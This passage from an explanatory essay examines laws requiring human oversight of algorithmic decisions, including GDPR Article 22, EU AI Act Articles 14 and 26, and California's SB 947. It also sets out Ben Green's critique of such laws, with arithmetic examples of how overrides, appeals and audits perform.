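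Article 22 mainly limits the allocation of decisions to algorithms, because an algorithm that only gives advice does not decide alone. A bank whose algorithm rejects loan applicants by itself needs one of the exceptions. The bank may fall outside the rule if a clerk makes the final decision after seeing a score, but not if the clerk approves every score without thinking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes British guidance that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. The United Kingdom has since replaced its version of the article with *Automated individual decision-making*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

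### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that only give advice. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can do, watch for faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

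Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weaker duty than preventing it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors who had taken a course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake, automation neglect, although the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A hospital that warned its staff only about automation bias could make automation neglect worse.

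The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for uses such as policing or border control. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 9% of them. But their errors are probably correlated, because both are comparing the same two similar faces. With a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm about 20%.

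The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. According to the National Law Review (2026), the earlier date applies to uses such as hiring, credit assessment and policing, and the later one to products such as medical devices. Software that reads chest X-rays would therefore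 probably have until August 2028.

### California's rule on firing

California's governor signed a narrower law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice that names someone to contact, and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

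The duties to corroborate and give notice depend on the word "primarily", but National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define it. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. If a faulty time clock recorded a worker as absent, a manager who checks the clock's records will agree with the system and add almost no evidence. Interviewing a colleague who saw the worker that day would be a much better test.

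Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed notification requirements even on businesses using "the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. In the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, the division of X-rays that produced the fewest errors had the AI decide about half of the cases by itself. Courts could read the law as prohibiting that division.

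### Reasons other than average accuracy

Even if an employer could show that its algorithm makes fewer mistaken dismissals than its managers do, there would still be reasons to want a person to decide. One is that somebody should answer for the decision. A manager who signs a dismissal can explain it to a court and may face consequences if it was reckless, whereas nobody can usefully punish an algorithm. But directors could also answer for a system they chose to install, so the accountable person need not review each case.

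The employee may also want a hearing. She might have private information that could change the result, for example that the system counted her approved sick leave as absence. A hearing can matter even when it doesn't change the result, since studies that Green cites found that people see algorithms' decisions as less fair than human ones and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. These are good reasons to let her speak to someone who has the authority to reverse the decision, but that person need not have made it.

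Some decisions also require a judgment about aims. A social worker has to weigh a child's safety against the harm of breaking up a family, and a risk prediction can't determine how much each should count. When individuals make this judgment, similar families may receive different treatment. The prediction may also influence how they weigh the aims. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

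Human review can also be worthwhile if it prevents rare but severe errors, even if it lowers accuracy. Overrides that are mostly wrong can still reduce total harm if the errors they prevent are much worse than the ones they create, as with missed pneumonia in the section on theory. For example, wrongly dismissing someone may do far more harm than keeping someone who should have been dismissed. But reviewers have to catch the serious errors, and the monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

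### Green's critique

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen on defendants and loans, argues that laws requiring human oversight of algorithms assume an ability to oversee them that people have not shown. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, proposals, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

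An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Giving the reviewer real discretion may not help, because most of the research Green reviews found that people override algorithms in harmful ways. Policies on meaningful input generally call for reviewers who are free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

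He also criticises guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, and a simple example supports him. If an algorithm is right on 98 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a perfect reviewer would override it twice. If a regulator expected ten overrides as proof of real involvement, at least eight of them would be wrong, and accuracy would be at most 92%. An override rate shows that reviewers intervene, but not whether they improve the decisions.

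Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentencing judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score can't change any decisions, there is no reason to use it. This is a little unfair to the court, since a score could affect other sentences without affecting this one. But he is right that telling judges to use discretion didn't establish whether the score was accurate or whether they could tell when it was wrong.

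The reviewer may also take the blame for decisions made higher up. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet, according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to give officers such a system.

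He would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness would depend on how the algorithm performs in tests of accuracy and fairness and on whether outsiders can inspect it.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
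|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would first test the combination on members of the public and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish the results with its reasons, and could adopt the system only after the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for a city is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

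Testing oversight before relying on it is sensible, but the tests would have to give professionals the extra facts they have at work. Otherwise the tests would repeat the main weakness of the experiments with online workers. The proposal would also require more evidence about an algorithm than about the people it would assist. Without that evidence, people decide alone, even if nobody has tested how well they do it. Green says, however, that an agency that rejects an algorithm could still reform its existing process in other ways.

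### Replies to the critique

Human oversight does sometimes correct algorithms. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County compensated for many scores that a computer fault had made too low, as Green acknowledges. In Dane County, the judge imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the algorithm would have led to. Green thinks an agency should improve or abandon any algorithm that needs many overrides, but even a good one may need some, for cases like Meehl's broken leg.

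The AI Act sets other requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 14 aims human oversight particularly at the risks that remain after suppliers have met them. Green's critique is therefore stronger against a court or agency that accepts a doubtful algorithm because a person has the final say than against the Act. The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which may even give regulators grounds to ask for the kind of evidence Green wants. But Article 14 doesn't specify a test, so a supplier might offer a training course and an override button as proof.

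Better design might also improve oversight, though Green calls this an open question. He lists some promising methods, such as having people decide before they see the algorithm's answer, or making them justify each override in writing to a supervisor. He doubts that these can fully solve the problem, because the agency adopted the system for predicting better than the person who has to check it. This is a serious difficulty when the reviewer and the system use the same information, but much less serious when the reviewer knows a decisive fact that isn't in the system's data.

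The reasons for requiring a hearing or an accountable official still apply even if reviewers don't improve accuracy. Green answers that a good reviewer can't make an unjust system acceptable. If a city should not be tracking people's faces at all, having reviewers catch the false matches would only make the practice harder to oppose.

### Overriding a case and supervising a system

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a particular output at the moment the algorithm produces it. His own proposal also relies on people to test the system, monitor it and vote on whether to use it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where people should have control. The evidence on overrides applies to some of these tasks much more than to others.

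| Task | What the person has to judge | How far the override studies apply |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding an output | whether the algorithm is wrong about this case | directly |
| Hearing an appeal | whether the person affected has shown that the decision was wrong | partly |
| Auditing | whether errors are too common or fall unfairly on one group | very little |
| Setting a threshold | how much worse one kind of error is than another | hardly at all |
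| Switching the system off | whether it has become too unreliable to use | very little |

Like other reviewers, someone hearing an appeal judges a single case, often knowing what the algorithm recommended, so she may make the same mistakes. But she sees a different mix of cases. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong decisions she sees and 30% of the right ones. If she reviewed all 1,000, she would correct 35 errors and create 285. If only 90 people appealed, 30 of whom had received a wrong decision, she would correct 21 errors and create 18, slightly improving accuracy with the same skill.

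An appeals process examines only the decisions that people challenge, which in this example leaves 20 wrong decisions unexamined. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they get one. An organisation that relies on appeals would also need to check some decisions that nobody has challenged.

An auditor who examines many cases together has evidence that a reviewer of single cases lacks. One defendant's rearrest doesn't show that his 30% risk score was wrong, but if 400 of 1,000 defendants with that score are arrested again, the score is almost certainly too low. People who can't tell which predictions to override may still be able to find such an error by counting. They would face the selective-labels problem if the court had jailed many of the defendants with that score, because they couldn't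 observe whether those defendants would have been arrested again if released.

Setting a threshold is largely a choice about values, and whether a person or an algorithm is more accurate in single cases is a poor guide to who should make it. In Dane County, where the algorithm was stricter than the judge, officials could have decided how much unnecessary bail they would accept to prevent a crime, then raised the cut-off once for everybody. A judge who instead overrides recommendations one by one may apply a different standard from other judges.

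Before a faulty system can be switched off, someone has to notice a pattern and have the authority to act on it. Correcting individual cases may not be enough, because people can do it without realising that the system has a fault, as the Allegheny screeners may have done. If workers correct cases without reporting it, managers may take longer to learn of the fault. An agency could look for sudden changes in the number or direction of overrides, which might reveal a fault even if many of the overrides were wrong.
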